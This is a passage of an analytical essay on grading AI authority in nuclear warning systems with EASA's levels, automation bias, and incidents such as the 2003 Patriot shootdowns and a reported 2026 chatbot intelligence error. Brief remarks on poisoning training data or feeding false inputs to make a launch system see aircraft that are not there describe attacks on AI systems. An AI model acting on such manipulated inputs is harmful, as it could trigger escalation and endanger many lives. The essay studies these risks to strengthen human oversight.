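Perimeter was meant for retaliation, but Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a state could also use automation to support aggression, for example by invading Estonia and threatening a nuclear attack on any NATO country that came to help. Such a threat is normally hard to believe because carrying it out would invite nuclear retaliation. Handing the decision to a computer could make the threat more convincing, since the computer would attack regardless of retaliation unless someone had programmed it to take that into account. The economist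 Thomas Schelling compared nuclear crises to two drivers heading for each other, where one can throw the steering wheel out of the car to show that only the other can swerve.

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether automating a nuclear threat changes how people respond to it. They surveyed two samples of the British public, of 800 and about 1,060 people, and 117 members of Parliament. Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030 and a Russian nuclear threat, which either Vladimir Putin or an automated system would carry out. In the first public sample, people put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automated. Twenty per cent strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11 per cent when Putin kept control.

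That was the easiest test. The first sample read that a computer, "rather than Putin", would make the final decision. The researchers removed this wording from the later studies and describe the evidence across all three studies as somewhat inconsistent. Respondents also learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on, which a real government might never know for certain.

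Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automation. Members of the public thought it made accidental nuclear use more likely, though members of Parliament did not. Explicit nuclear threats, whether automated or not, also increased public support for military spending more than a vague threat did, so a state that made one might later face a better-armed opponent.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* raises two objections that apply to any automated launch system. Opponents could manipulate the input data, and there are no data from nuclear wars to train on. The first objection is serious here, because somebody who wanted a war could try to make the system detect NATO aircraft that were not there. The second matters less for a system that only has to detect aircraft or missiles. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls for nuclear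 states to commit, ideally in a binding agreement, to human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. It also proposes automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled steps towards nuclear escalation. A state that wanted to benefit from automated threats would have a reason to refuse both.

The obvious way to make such a system safer is to let a person override it, which would lower it from 3B to 3A or below. But an opponent who knew about the override could hope that somebody would use it, so the threat would lose some force. A state might therefore keep the override but deny that it exists. A government making nuclear threats would thus have an incentive to overstate its system's authority, whereas an aircraft manufacturer has an incentive to understate it, because a lower level means fewer objectives to meet.

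## Linked aids, changing modes and software updates

EASA's AI level is fixed at a system's highest capability. EASA contrasts this with scales of automation, on which a system can move up or down with the phase of flight or after a failure. For example, when the autopilot fails on the way into Frankfurt, the aircraft drops down an automation scale, but the virtual co-pilot Proxima stays at level 2B.

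A regulator has good reasons to want a fixed grade. Developers need to know before they start building which objectives they must meet, and they can't add explanations to a display while it is in use in flight. A fixed grade also provides a common scale for cockpits, control rooms and maintenance hangars.

The grade does not show when a system uses its full capability, or what the person can do at that moment. One 2A warning aid might forward alerts automatically every day, while another might do so only after a general has declared a crisis. An officer who moved from one to the other would have a very different job, even though both aids have the same grade.

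### Where the system ends

The level also depends on where the developer draws the system's boundary. Suppose a warning aid flags tracks (1A), an assessment aid recommends a judgement on the attack (1B) and a planning aid ranks responses (1B). Three officers use them, and each decides what to pass on to the next. A developer then combines the aids into one system whose high-level task is to advise the leader. The combined system takes the highest level among its parts, so it is 1B however many 1B aids it includes.

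The result changes if software passes the outputs on. The levels in this table are again inferences from EASA's criteria.

| Arrangement | Warning aid | Assessment aid | Planning aid | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers pass on each output | 1A | 1B | 1B | 1B |
| Software passes outputs on while officers watch and can stop it | 2A | 2A | 1B | 2A |
| Software passes outputs on, and only the leader's briefer remains | No separate level | No separate level | No separate level | Arguably 1B |

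The order of the last two rows is strange because removing two officers appears to lower the level. While the officers are at their consoles, they are end users. When the system passes on a track before the warning officer has judged it, that is an automatic action within the officer's task. If the developer removes the consoles, the only end user left is the briefer, who receives a recommended response and can reject it. Flagging the track and assessing the attack become internal steps, which are not graded separately because of the rule against splitting tasks.

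EASA could answer that its highest-level rule also applies to a system's components, so the automatic handovers still count. The rule on doubtful cases would support this. But a developer who wanted level 1B would have a reasonable argument from EASA's own text. An assessor could settle the matter by asking, as with discarded alarms, whether an officer would otherwise have judged the track.

EASA's worked examples do not settle whether linking an aid to another system raises the aid's level. Linking the landing system to an autopilot would probably raise the landing system's level, but the network that improves trajectory forecasts stays at 1A because many steps separate its estimates from any decision.

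Counting the steps makes sense if something checks the estimate along the way. Eurocontrol, which manages Europe's air traffic network, requires the software around the trajectory network to test that network's predictions against set criteria and to have another way of calculating them, such as a conventional table of aircraft performance. A chain of nuclear aids could have as many steps but no checks.

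Linked systems can also fail together. In its safety assessment, Eurocontrol assumes that the neural network, the software around it and other critical processes will all suffer if the computers they share run out of memory or processing capacity. The alternative calculation runs in the surrounding software, so it could fail along with the network it is supposed to replace. Eurocontrol therefore requires load tests and monitoring of the computers. Three nuclear aids on one set of servers would have the same weakness, whatever their levels of AI authority.

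### Three approvals from one piece of evidence

Suppose three officers review every report of an attack in turn, and any of them can reject it. Each catches 90 per cent of false reports. If each has separate evidence, such as infrared data, radar returns and a telephone line to another command post, the share of false reports that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that only the first officer sees sensor data. The second and third see only the product the first has approved, perhaps a track labelled "confirmed". They have little to compare it with, so each catches only 10 per cent of the false reports that reach them. The share that gets past all three officers is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1 per cent, or 81 out of 1,000 false reports instead of one. Every aid is still Level 1, and three people still approve every report that goes forward.

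Restoring the second officer's radar data would raise that officer's catch rate to 90 per cent and cut the share from 8.1 per cent to 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.9 per cent. Adding a fourth officer who saw only the approved product would cut it only to 7.3 per cent. A government that wanted to strengthen human control would do better to give an existing reviewer another source of evidence than to add another such officer.

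All these rates are invented. The first calculation also assumes that the officers' mistakes are independent, which probably makes its result too low, because a report that fools one officer is likely to be harder than average to spot. If one false report in a hundred fooled every officer, as might happen if exercise data appeared on every display, at least 1 per cent would get through, ten times the original figure.

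Independent review can also block true reports. If three independent officers each wrongly rejected 5 per cent of true attack reports, they would between them stop about 14 per cent. A state that planned to launch before impact would consider that a serious fault.

When designers duplicate an equipment function to make it more reliable, EASA asks them to check that items which should be independent have "uncorrelated errors". An assessor of a warning centre could also check whether the officers' errors are uncorrelated.

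### A crisis setting, a lost sensor and a shorter deadline

EASA's scheme handles settings meant for a crisis fairly well. Suppose an aid normally only flags tracks, but commanders can switch on automatic forwarding in a crisis. Because EASA grades an aid's full capability, this one is at least 2A from its first day in service, even if nobody ever uses the setting. The developer must therefore design, before any crisis, a way for officers to check and stop the forwarded alerts.

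This works only if the developer declares the setting. If staff at a command post write their own script two years later to forward the alerts, the paperwork will still list the level as 1A until somebody reports the change.

A lost sensor is a more difficult case. If the radar fails and the aid continues with satellite data alone, its capability has not grown, so it is still 1A. EASA does ask developers to plan for degraded modes. They should monitor whether the model's inputs are still within the conditions it was built for, and users should have procedures for when they are not. The system should also show users how a partial failure affects the results and, where possible, what other sources they can use.

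Those measures help if the radar feeds the aid. But the radar may be a separate system that officers use to check the aid, which puts it outside the boundary. If the officers then lost the radar, they would have no other way to check the aid, which could keep working as its developer promised and display no warning.

A shorter deadline can change how officers use an aid, and possibly its level, even when the aid and its inputs stay the same. Suppose commanders cut the time for reviewing an alert from two minutes to 20 seconds. Officers who used to consult the radar may now have time only to read the approved product. In the example above, that would move the centre from 0.1 per cent towards 8.1 per cent. The Level 1 aids would stay at Level 1, but a 2A aid might not stay at 2A, because that level requires the end user to be able to cross-check every decision. If 20 seconds is too short for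 that, the aid is closer to 3A.

Air traffic rules would at least count the new deadline as a change, because they require service providers to put changes to procedures and personnel, as well as hardware and software, through change management. A warning centre should probably do the same. Otherwise a one-line order could change what officers can check without requiring any reassessment.

### Retraining and new data

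Issue 02 covers only models that are "frozen" when EASA approves them. A classifier that kept learning from each day's infrared data would be out of scope, but a developer could retrain it offline and submit the new version.

Retraining by itself does not change the AI level. A classifier that learns to recognise a new type of missile still only flags tracks. But the developer needs new evidence of how it performs, because the earlier tests were on a different model. EASA warned the Asia-Pacific authorities that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates. A retrained classifier might detect more launches overall but make mistakes in conditions where officers had learned to trust the old version.

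It is not obvious when an updated model becomes a different system. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, gives the example of a hospital that uses AI to sort emergency patients. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains the model nightly for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces a new kind of explanation. The hospital's engineers also make changes without the provider's direct oversight. Accuracy stays stable, but doctors notice that the explanations for different patients have become the same. The provider insists it is still the same system, while many of the doctors want a full reassessment.

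Ferrario proposes that an AI system remains the same only if its function, the requirements for working properly, and how well it meets them all stay the same. The hospital's system would probably fail this test, unless the provider had planned for the changes. The test seems too strict if applied literally to a missile classifier, since an update that halved its false alarms would make it a new system. The allowance for planned changes is more useful. A nuclear authority could approve a retraining plan in advance, with fixed sensors and limits on the error rates, and reassess the classifier whenever the developer went outside the plan.

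Adding a data feed to an aid can matter more than retraining it. Suppose the assessment aid begins to take the warning aid's confidence figure as an input. Both aids keep their levels, but their agreement is now much weaker evidence. The same problem arises if several command posts replace their separate programs with one model. In June 1980, conflicting displays at different posts helped officers to recognise a false alarm, but posts that shared a model might all show the same mistake.

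New feeds also give attackers more ways in. EASA warns about small changes to inputs that cause large errors in outputs, and about attackers who alter the training data. It adds that an AI application's initial protection may degrade faster than that of standard aviation technology, because researchers have not found defences that work in all cases. A feed that was safe to connect when EASA's criteria were first applied may therefore need to be reassessed, even if nobody has changed it.

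### Language models with new tools

A language-model agent is a language model that can use other software, such as a search engine or a messaging system, to carry out a task. Giving it another tool can raise its level without any change to the model. Take an agent that writes factual summaries for an assessment officer, at 1A:

- With a tool for searching records of past launches, it would still be 1A.
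- With a simulator that let it compare responses and recommend one, it would be 1B.
- With permission to redirect a satellite, or to send its summary to other command posts, it would be at least 2A, and higher if the officer could not stop it.

The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, could be identical in all these versions, so an assessor who checked only that the approved model was still in use would miss the change. Even if Issue 02 does not cover language models, its classification criteria are clear enough to classify these versions.

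Under EASA's objectives for models that developers buy ready-made, the applicant should analyse the functions it does not intend to use and prepare to deactivate them. There might be few such functions in a model that only recognises runways, but nobody could list everything that a general-purpose language model can do. An assessor could instead base the grade on the tools and network connections that the agent can reach, which are easier to list. An agent that can write and run its own code can make tools that nobody listed, so its grade should reflect anything its access permissions would allow.

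### When a change calls for a new level

EASA's objective on classification does not specify when a system must be classified again. The clearest precedent is the landing system, which would need a new classification if its developer connected it to an autopilot. EASA does say that "new classification criteria" may be necessary when a company wants to change an approved design that involves AI, but those criteria are for classifying the design change as minor or major, which affects how closely the regulator examines it, and a change could be major without changing the AI level.

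The provisions on continuous safety assessment do not mention a new level either. EASA asks developers to record operational data and to set metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods, so they can tell whether their design assumptions still hold. If an assumption no longer holds, for example because the data now reaching a model differ from its training data, the organisation has to investigate and correct the problem.

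A duty to reclassify still follows from how applicants justify the level. They base it on the end users, their high-level tasks, the division of those tasks and the system's full capability. If a change affects any of these, or monitoring shows that the original description was wrong, the justification does not describe the actual system. Suppose the developer wrote that officers would judge each alert before it went forward, but records show that the aid regularly sends alerts before anyone has opened them. The aid then needs a new level, even though nobody has updated the aid itself.

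The EU's AI Act is more explicit about when a system needs reassessment. A provider must repeat the conformity assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", which is roughly a change that was not planned for in the first assessment and that affects either compliance or the intended purpose. EASA wrote its draft rules in response to the Act's section on requirements for high-risk systems, so aviation's own procedures would presumably still govern design changes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) goes further. It sets out a scale for AI in robots and other physical machines, and reserves the top level for systems whose operators keep checking whether the evidence still justifies their system's current authority.

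### How much the cautious rules cover

EASA can defend a fixed level by pointing out that its rules on full capability and doubtful cases err on the side of caution. If the level is wrong when an aid is using less than its full capability, it is too high, and the developer has done more work than that use required.

This defence works well when the system gains capability and somebody declares the gain. It covers the crisis setting, the agent's listed tools and a linked aid that forwards alerts while officers watch. It would also cover the merged system with a single briefer, if the assessor treated that as a doubtful case.

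It does not cover the lost radar, the shorter deadline or the three officers with one source of evidence. In those cases people can check less, although the aid can do no more than before. Raising a 1A aid to 1B as a precaution would give the officers better explanations but no second source of data. The rules also do not help with a retrained model that makes new kinds of mistakes, or with a tool that someone adds after approval without reporting it.

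EASA could fairly reply that the level was never meant to cover all these problems, and that continuous safety assessment should catch those it misses. This argument is more convincing in aviation. Europe's network handles about 30,000 flights and receives some five million position reports on a normal day, so engineers can soon compare predicted climbs with real ones. A missile-warning centre has plenty of harmless heat signals to learn from, but few serious alerts and, hopefully, no attacks.

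The centre could test its officers by inserting false reports into exercises, but it would have to keep them out of the live system carefully, as the alarm of November 1979 showed. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one false report in 1,000 gets past all three officers, it would have to run about 3,000 tests without a failure. At one test a day, that would take more than eight years, and any update that changed what the officers saw could mean starting again.

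## Whether people keep the authority the level gives them

EASA's level describes assigned authority, the share of decision-making that a design leaves to the person. Authority in use is the share that the person exercises in practice. An officer who accepts every output has the same assigned authority as one who checks them all, but uses less of it.

Automation bias is the usual reason people exercise less authority than the level gives them. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by confirming a launch that never happened. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the aid gave no alert, for example by missing a real launch that the display doesn't show.

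### A measure of authority in use

When an officer and an aid agree, nobody can tell from the outcome which of them decided. The informative cases are those in which the aid is wrong and the officer, before seeing its output, had judged correctly. The share of these cases in which the officer keeps the correct judgement can serve as a measure of authority in use. Call it the retention rate:

retention rate = correct first judgements kept ÷ all correct first judgements that a wrong aid contradicted

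Suppose three officers judge the same 100 alerts in an exercise, first alone and then with an aid that gets 80 of them right. Alone, each officer correctly judges 64 of the 80 alerts that the aid gets right and 15 of the 20 that it gets wrong, for a total of 79. The officer and the aid both misjudge the other five of those 20, and the officer still gets them wrong when using the aid.

| Officer | Correct judgements kept when the aid is wrong | Own errors corrected when the aid is right | Final score |
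|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts the aid's answer | 0 of 15 | 16 of 16 | 80 |
| Never accepts it | 15 of 15 | 0 of 16 | 79 |
| Weighs it against the data | 12 of 15 | 12 of 16 | 88 |

The retention rates are 0, 100 and 80 per cent. The officer who always gives way and the one who never does get nearly the same final score, although the aid makes all the decisions in the first case and none in the second. The middle column matters too, because an officer can reach perfect retention by ignoring the aid, which makes the aid useless.

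A low retention rate can be sensible. If an officer is right 90 per cent of the time and an aid is right 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors, they would disagree 108 times over 1,000 alerts, and the aid would be right in 99 of those cases. An officer with no further evidence should defer to the aid every time they disagree, which gives a retention rate of zero. The officer has then handed over the decision, even though this is not automation bias, which means relying on an aid more than its reliability warrants. A government that has promised human control over the actions that inform a nuclear decision needs to know about that handover even if it improves accuracy.

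The measure also requires a first judgement, but an officer whose screen always shows the aid's label beside the data may never form one. Researchers can instead compare people who have an aid with people who do not.

### Missed events and wrong advice

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people working with and without an automated aid. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft by tracking a target and watching gauges. Half had an aid that monitored the gauges and told them when to respond. These students knew that the aid was very reliable but imperfect, and that the gauges were always right.

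Students with the aid responded to 59 per cent of the events it failed to report, while students without an aid responded to 97 per cent. Those with the aid followed its wrong recommendations about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted the aid.

These results imply rough retention rates. If the students with an aid would otherwise have noticed 97 per cent of events, they still noticed about 61 per cent of those when the aid failed to report them. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, the rate was about 35 per cent, assuming that every student would have read the gauges correctly alone. The missed events are more worrying for a warning centre, because the correct data were in front of the students throughout. Putting raw infrared data on an officer's second screen would not guarantee that the officer looked at it.

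*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments and ranked the systems by degree of automation, which combines how many of a person's functions a machine supports and how much of each it does. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also left people less aware of the situation and worse at coping when the automation failed. These harms were most likely once automation went beyond analysing information to selecting an action.

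That boundary is close to EASA's line between levels 1A and 1B, since both are based on the model by Parasuraman and colleagues. The finding is probably the best experimental support for EASA's scale, because it suggests that the level predicts something about how people behave, but it is an average across laboratory tasks.

### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

The largest experiment on a military task recorded people's judgements before and after they received advice, and both are needed to calculate the retention rate. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to judge whether an aircraft was their own side's or the enemy's from features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with time limits of 7 or 10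 seconds and some features hidden. In most of these rounds, they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still in testing.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice, with a modelled chance of 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. People also switched more often in harder rounds, and less often if they had done well during practice. This outcome counts every change of answer, including sensible ones, so it measures reliance on advice but not how many correct judgements people gave up.

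A follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), comes closer by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. It compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. In the easier rounds, when the AI was wrong, the modelled chance of switching to its answer was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for practice scores, attitudes to AI, age and sex.

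These figures imply retention rates of about 92 and 82 per cent, which are probably too high. The number of trials suggests that the researchers counted every easier round with wrong AI advice, including rounds in which the participant had already chosen the wrong answer and so had no correct judgement to abandon. Dividing by the share who were right at first gives a rough correction. In practice rounds, cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and civilians 52 per cent. If each group did as well in the easier rounds, cadets abandoned 11 per cent of their correct judgements and civilians 35 per cent, for retention rates of about 89 and 65 per cent.

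The civilian figure should be read with caution because 52 per cent is hardly better than guessing between two answers. Many of the civilians' correct first answers were therefore lucky, and they had little reason to defend them. The cadets better represent people who know their task. They would still lose about one correct judgement in nine, even though they could check the answer against a printed guide in those rounds.

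### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. According to Horowitz and Kahn, an error in an automated aid started a cascade of human and machine failures, and an organisational habit of defaulting to automatic settings contributed to it.

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot missile battery near the Kuwaiti border destroyed a British Tornado on its way home. Britain's Ministry of Defence published its inquiry's findings in 2004. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have marked it as friendly, had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew had a limited picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide,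 and their training had focused on recognising generic threats and taught them little about spotting false alarms. They fired because they believed they were defending themselves. Investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 after the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to later accounts, an officer ordered the launchers made ready, and because a battery was in automatic mode, it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

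Patriot ran on conventional software, so it would have no AI level under Issue 02. If it had used a learned classifier, the aid used by the crew that shot down the Tornado would have been 1A or 1B, since it supplied a label and people decided to fire. The battery in automatic mode would have been at least 2A, and arguably 3A, because no one had approved the shot. The crew with full assigned authority killed two people, one more than the automatic battery. Two incidents are too few to establish rates, but they do show that a low level gives little protection when the crew has a minute to decide and no other source of information.

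Nobody can calculate a retention rate for the crew in the Tornado case, because there is no record of what they thought before they saw the classification. They also had few means of forming a separate opinion.

*Patriot System Performance* (2005), a report by a task force of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board, examined the wider pattern. Iraq fired about nine ballistic missiles at targets that Patriot defended, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic, and its operators were trained to trust the software. Those procedures and that training would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq almost everything in the sky was friendly. The task force recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

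### The Chinese ship

In September 2026 CNN reported a case in which an AI system only supplied information (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). According to the article, a report circulated through the American military that spring, during the war with Iran, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

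*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises an incident that four sources described to CNN. An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Military aircraft were already in the air, and armed personnel were preparing to board, when officials examined the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. One source said the episode "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

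The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond either. Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. Their letter refers to "potential AI-hallucination", and *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (IANS, 2026) notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish what happened. The account therefore depends on four anonymous sources.

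Keating (2026) says in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that the incident appears to be a textbook example of automation bias. That may be right, but no one has reported what the analyst believed before asking the chatbot. If the analyst had no opinion about the cargo, there was no correct judgement to give up and the retention rate does not apply. The chatbot's advice would then have been the first judgement, leaving the analyst with nothing to compare it to.

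By EASA's criteria, a system that only identified cargo and arranged the answer in a standard format would be level 1A. The commanders who acted on the report were not the chatbot's end users. The report looked like any other, so they apparently had no reason to suspect that a chatbot had supplied its central claim. Shanahan had warned of something very close to this a year earlier.

The officials who went back to the sources did exercise their authority, and they succeeded because they did not rely on the finished report alone. It is hard to know how often this happens, because an error that nobody catches may never be recognized as an AI error. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, comparable errors had occurred before and the services had no common standard for catching them.

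### Why people give way

When time is short, staff drop the slowest checks first, and in a warning centre those tend to be the ones that use separate evidence, such as a call to the radar operators. The national leader has a larger decision to make and cannot personally check any of the data. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could also overwhelm decision-makers with information in a crisis. A leader's best protection against time pressure is therefore probably an acceptable option to wait, since extra data would only take more time to hear.

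People are less watchful for rare events. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment in which people looked for objects in cluttered pictures, much as airport screeners do. They missed 7 per cent of the objects when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when one picture in a hundred did. Wrong outputs from a good aid would be rarer still. If an aid erred once in 1,000 alerts and an officer saw two alerts a week, the officer would wait almost ten years on average for the first error. Most officers would change posts before seeing the aid fail. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues similarly found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A leader will probably have no experience of the system's real alerts, right or wrong, and will have to rely on the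 staff's opinion of it.

Loss of skill weakens people's authority more slowly. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found such growths fell from 28.4 per cent before the introduction to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. But a warning officer who has stopped reading raw infrared data could well lose skill in the same way.

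The retention rate would not show this decline. In the earlier example, the officer who weighed the aid's answers initially judged 15 of the 20 alerts that the aid got wrong correctly, and kept 12 of those judgements. If the officer's skill faded until only 5 first judgements were right, and the officer kept 4, retention would still be 80 per cent, but the officer would catch 4 of the aid's errors instead of 12. Anyone using the measure should therefore report how often people judge correctly before they see the aid's output. For a leader, the skill at risk is questioning a briefer, and most leaders already get little practice at doing that about missile warnings.

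If officers are penalised for overriding the aid, they can protect their careers by deferring to it. An officer who passes on a false alert has followed procedure, but blocking a true alert may have endangered the country. Paperwork also encourages deference if officers must write a justification only when they disagree with the aid. (Petrov said his superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep up his log in 1983.) A centre could reduce this pressure by requiring a short reason for agreeing as well.

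People sometimes defer to an algorithm because they are ordered to. Kahn and colleagues argue that if procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation and is not automation bias. Accounts differ on why personnel deferred to Lavender, a system that Israel used to identify suspected Hamas members. Keating cites reporting that Israeli personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for it, whereas Kahn and colleagues say its use reflected the levels of confidence that commanders had decided to accept. On either account, an exercise would show that people rarely kept their authority. Training might help with automation bias, but correcting deference caused by an order requires changing the order.

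A national leader has no superior to fear, and the stakes may make the leader less willing to trust a warning, because a launch in response to a false one cannot be undone. A leader whose submarines could still retaliate after an attack is under less pressure to believe a warning, and may be harder to persuade than the officer who passed it on.

Fluent explanations can make a wrong answer more persuasive. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) tested this with language models in *What large language models know and what people think they know*. People who read the models' default explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations raised their confidence further, even when the answers were no more accurate. The participants were not soldiers and had no deadline, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a warning centre, but the case of the Chinese ship suggests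 that the general problem does. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to question their data, but that AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from.

This complicates EASA's approach, which adds explanations at level 1B to help people judge a recommendation. An explanation helps if it leads the officer back to the evidence, for example by plotting the new heat signal beside those of known launches. But a well-written paragraph on why the signal is probably a missile might lower the retention rate. A leader would usually hear only a briefer's summary, perhaps drafted by a model, which could omit any doubts in the original.

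### Evidence that people resist

People also reject aids that they ought to trust. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which a single failure increased distrust of a system that was normally very reliable. The 1988 *Vincennes* disaster may be an example. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the cruiser's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The Navy could not have learned about that error from a retention rate, because the crew's mistake was to overrule a correct aid.

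Kahn and colleagues conclude from their experiment that people reject correct advice far more often than they accept wrong advice. By their count, civilians and cadets each rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, while civilians accepted wrong advice in 9 per cent and cadets in 3.9 per cent. The comparison looks shaky, and it does not establish that distrust is the bigger problem. The advice was right in only about half the trials, so the 45 per cent figure would mean that people rejected roughly nine-tenths of the correct advice they received. More likely, the count includes people who already agreed with the advice and kept their answer.

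Its evidence on training is more encouraging. Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing. Civilians switched at almost the same rate in both cases, 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. The cadets seem to have used what they knew about the adviser's reliability, which is what a trainer would want. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot prove that training caused this, since the cadets also knew more about AI than the civilians, were better at identifying the aircraft and took the survey three years later. Still, a warning centre could easily tell its officers how the aid had performed in tests, and in which conditions it had done badly.

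Unlike survey participants, nuclear officers are in the habit of demanding confirmation. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater (1980) reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that 147 warnings between January 1979 and June 1980 were serious enough for officers to assess whether they might be an attack. The officers dismissed all of them, almost two a week. They worked in teams, compared sensor readings and could telephone other command posts.

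This record is strong evidence that people can keep their authority in a warning centre, but it favours the successes, because a false alarm that officers failed to stop could have led to a nuclear war that left nobody to study the record. The officers' habit of doubting warnings may also depend on how often the old systems were wrong. Officers who dismissed two false warnings a week had regular practice and good reason to doubt the next one. A classifier that removed nearly all false warnings would make the centre safer on most days, but it would also take away the experience that made the officers sceptical.

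### How far the laboratory results transfer

The experiments differ from a warning centre in ways that could make their results too high or too low. Survey participants worked alone for a few minutes, with no training in the job and nothing at stake. Officers have colleagues, procedures and a strong reason to be careful, so the results may exaggerate how easily they would give way.

On the other hand, the aircraft experiments could understate the problem. The advice was wrong about half the time, so participants who could identify the aircraft had many chances to notice bad advice, even without feedback after the practice rounds. An officer whose aid had been right for years would have far less reason to suspect it. Participants could also compare the aircraft with a guide, whereas an officer may have only the satellite data that the aid has already processed.

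The effect would probably go in the same direction among officers judging missile warnings. It appears among students, survey participants and cadets, and Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found similar errors among airline pilots in a simulator in 1998. But 89 per cent, or any other rate from identifying drawings of aircraft, is not a valid estimate for those officers.

### Measuring authority in use in exercises

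A warning centre could measure how often its own officers keep a correct judgement when the aid is wrong. During simulated alerts, trainers would plant errors in the aid's output, have officers record a judgement before seeing the output, and compare that judgement with what the officers then reported. If the true rate were about 80 per cent, about 60 cases in which the aid was wrong and the officer was right at first would be enough to estimate it to within about ten percentage points.

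The planted errors should be rare, or officers will learn to expect them. If one alert in 50 contains an error, and officers are right at first in three-quarters of those cases, getting 60 usable cases would take 80 errors and 4,000 simulated alerts. A centre with 60 officers would need about 67 alerts per officer, and somewhat more because one officer's answers tend to resemble each other. This is a lot of training time, but it is feasible over a year or so. It is also much easier than showing that hardly any false report gets past a whole chain of officers.

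Writing down a first judgement may make officers more likely to stand by it. To check for this, trainers could give some officers the data without the aid and others the data with a wrong output from the aid, then compare how many in each group reached the right answer. Officers would probably be more willing to overrule the aid in an exercise than on a real night shift, because they would know that the result had no consequences for their careers or their country. A low rate of overruling in exercises would therefore be a serious warning, while a high rate would be weaker reassurance.

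The exercise should also vary the conditions. The same officers might keep 90 per cent of their correct judgements with two minutes and a working radar, but only 40 per cent with 20 seconds and no radar. An average would hide the lower figure, which matters most. Trainers should repeat the exercise after a major update to the aid, and include sessions without it to check whether the officers' own skill is holding up.

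National leaders are much harder to measure because they rarely take part in nuclear exercises, and no president would complete 60 simulated attacks. Researchers could instead test former officials, giving them all the same sensor evidence but varying the aid's conclusion. If most waited when the aid reported a false alarm and launched when it reported an attack, the aid's conclusion would be determining their decisions, even though a person gave every order.

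## Objections to grading by level, and other ways to grade

If a warning centre measured how often its officers defer to a faulty aid, the aid's AI level might not have predicted the result. Some researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, would expect this. They have argued for years over "levels of automation", a family of scales that dates back to work by Sheridan and Verplank in 1978. EASA's scale belongs to this family because it builds on the later model by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens.

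### The case against levels

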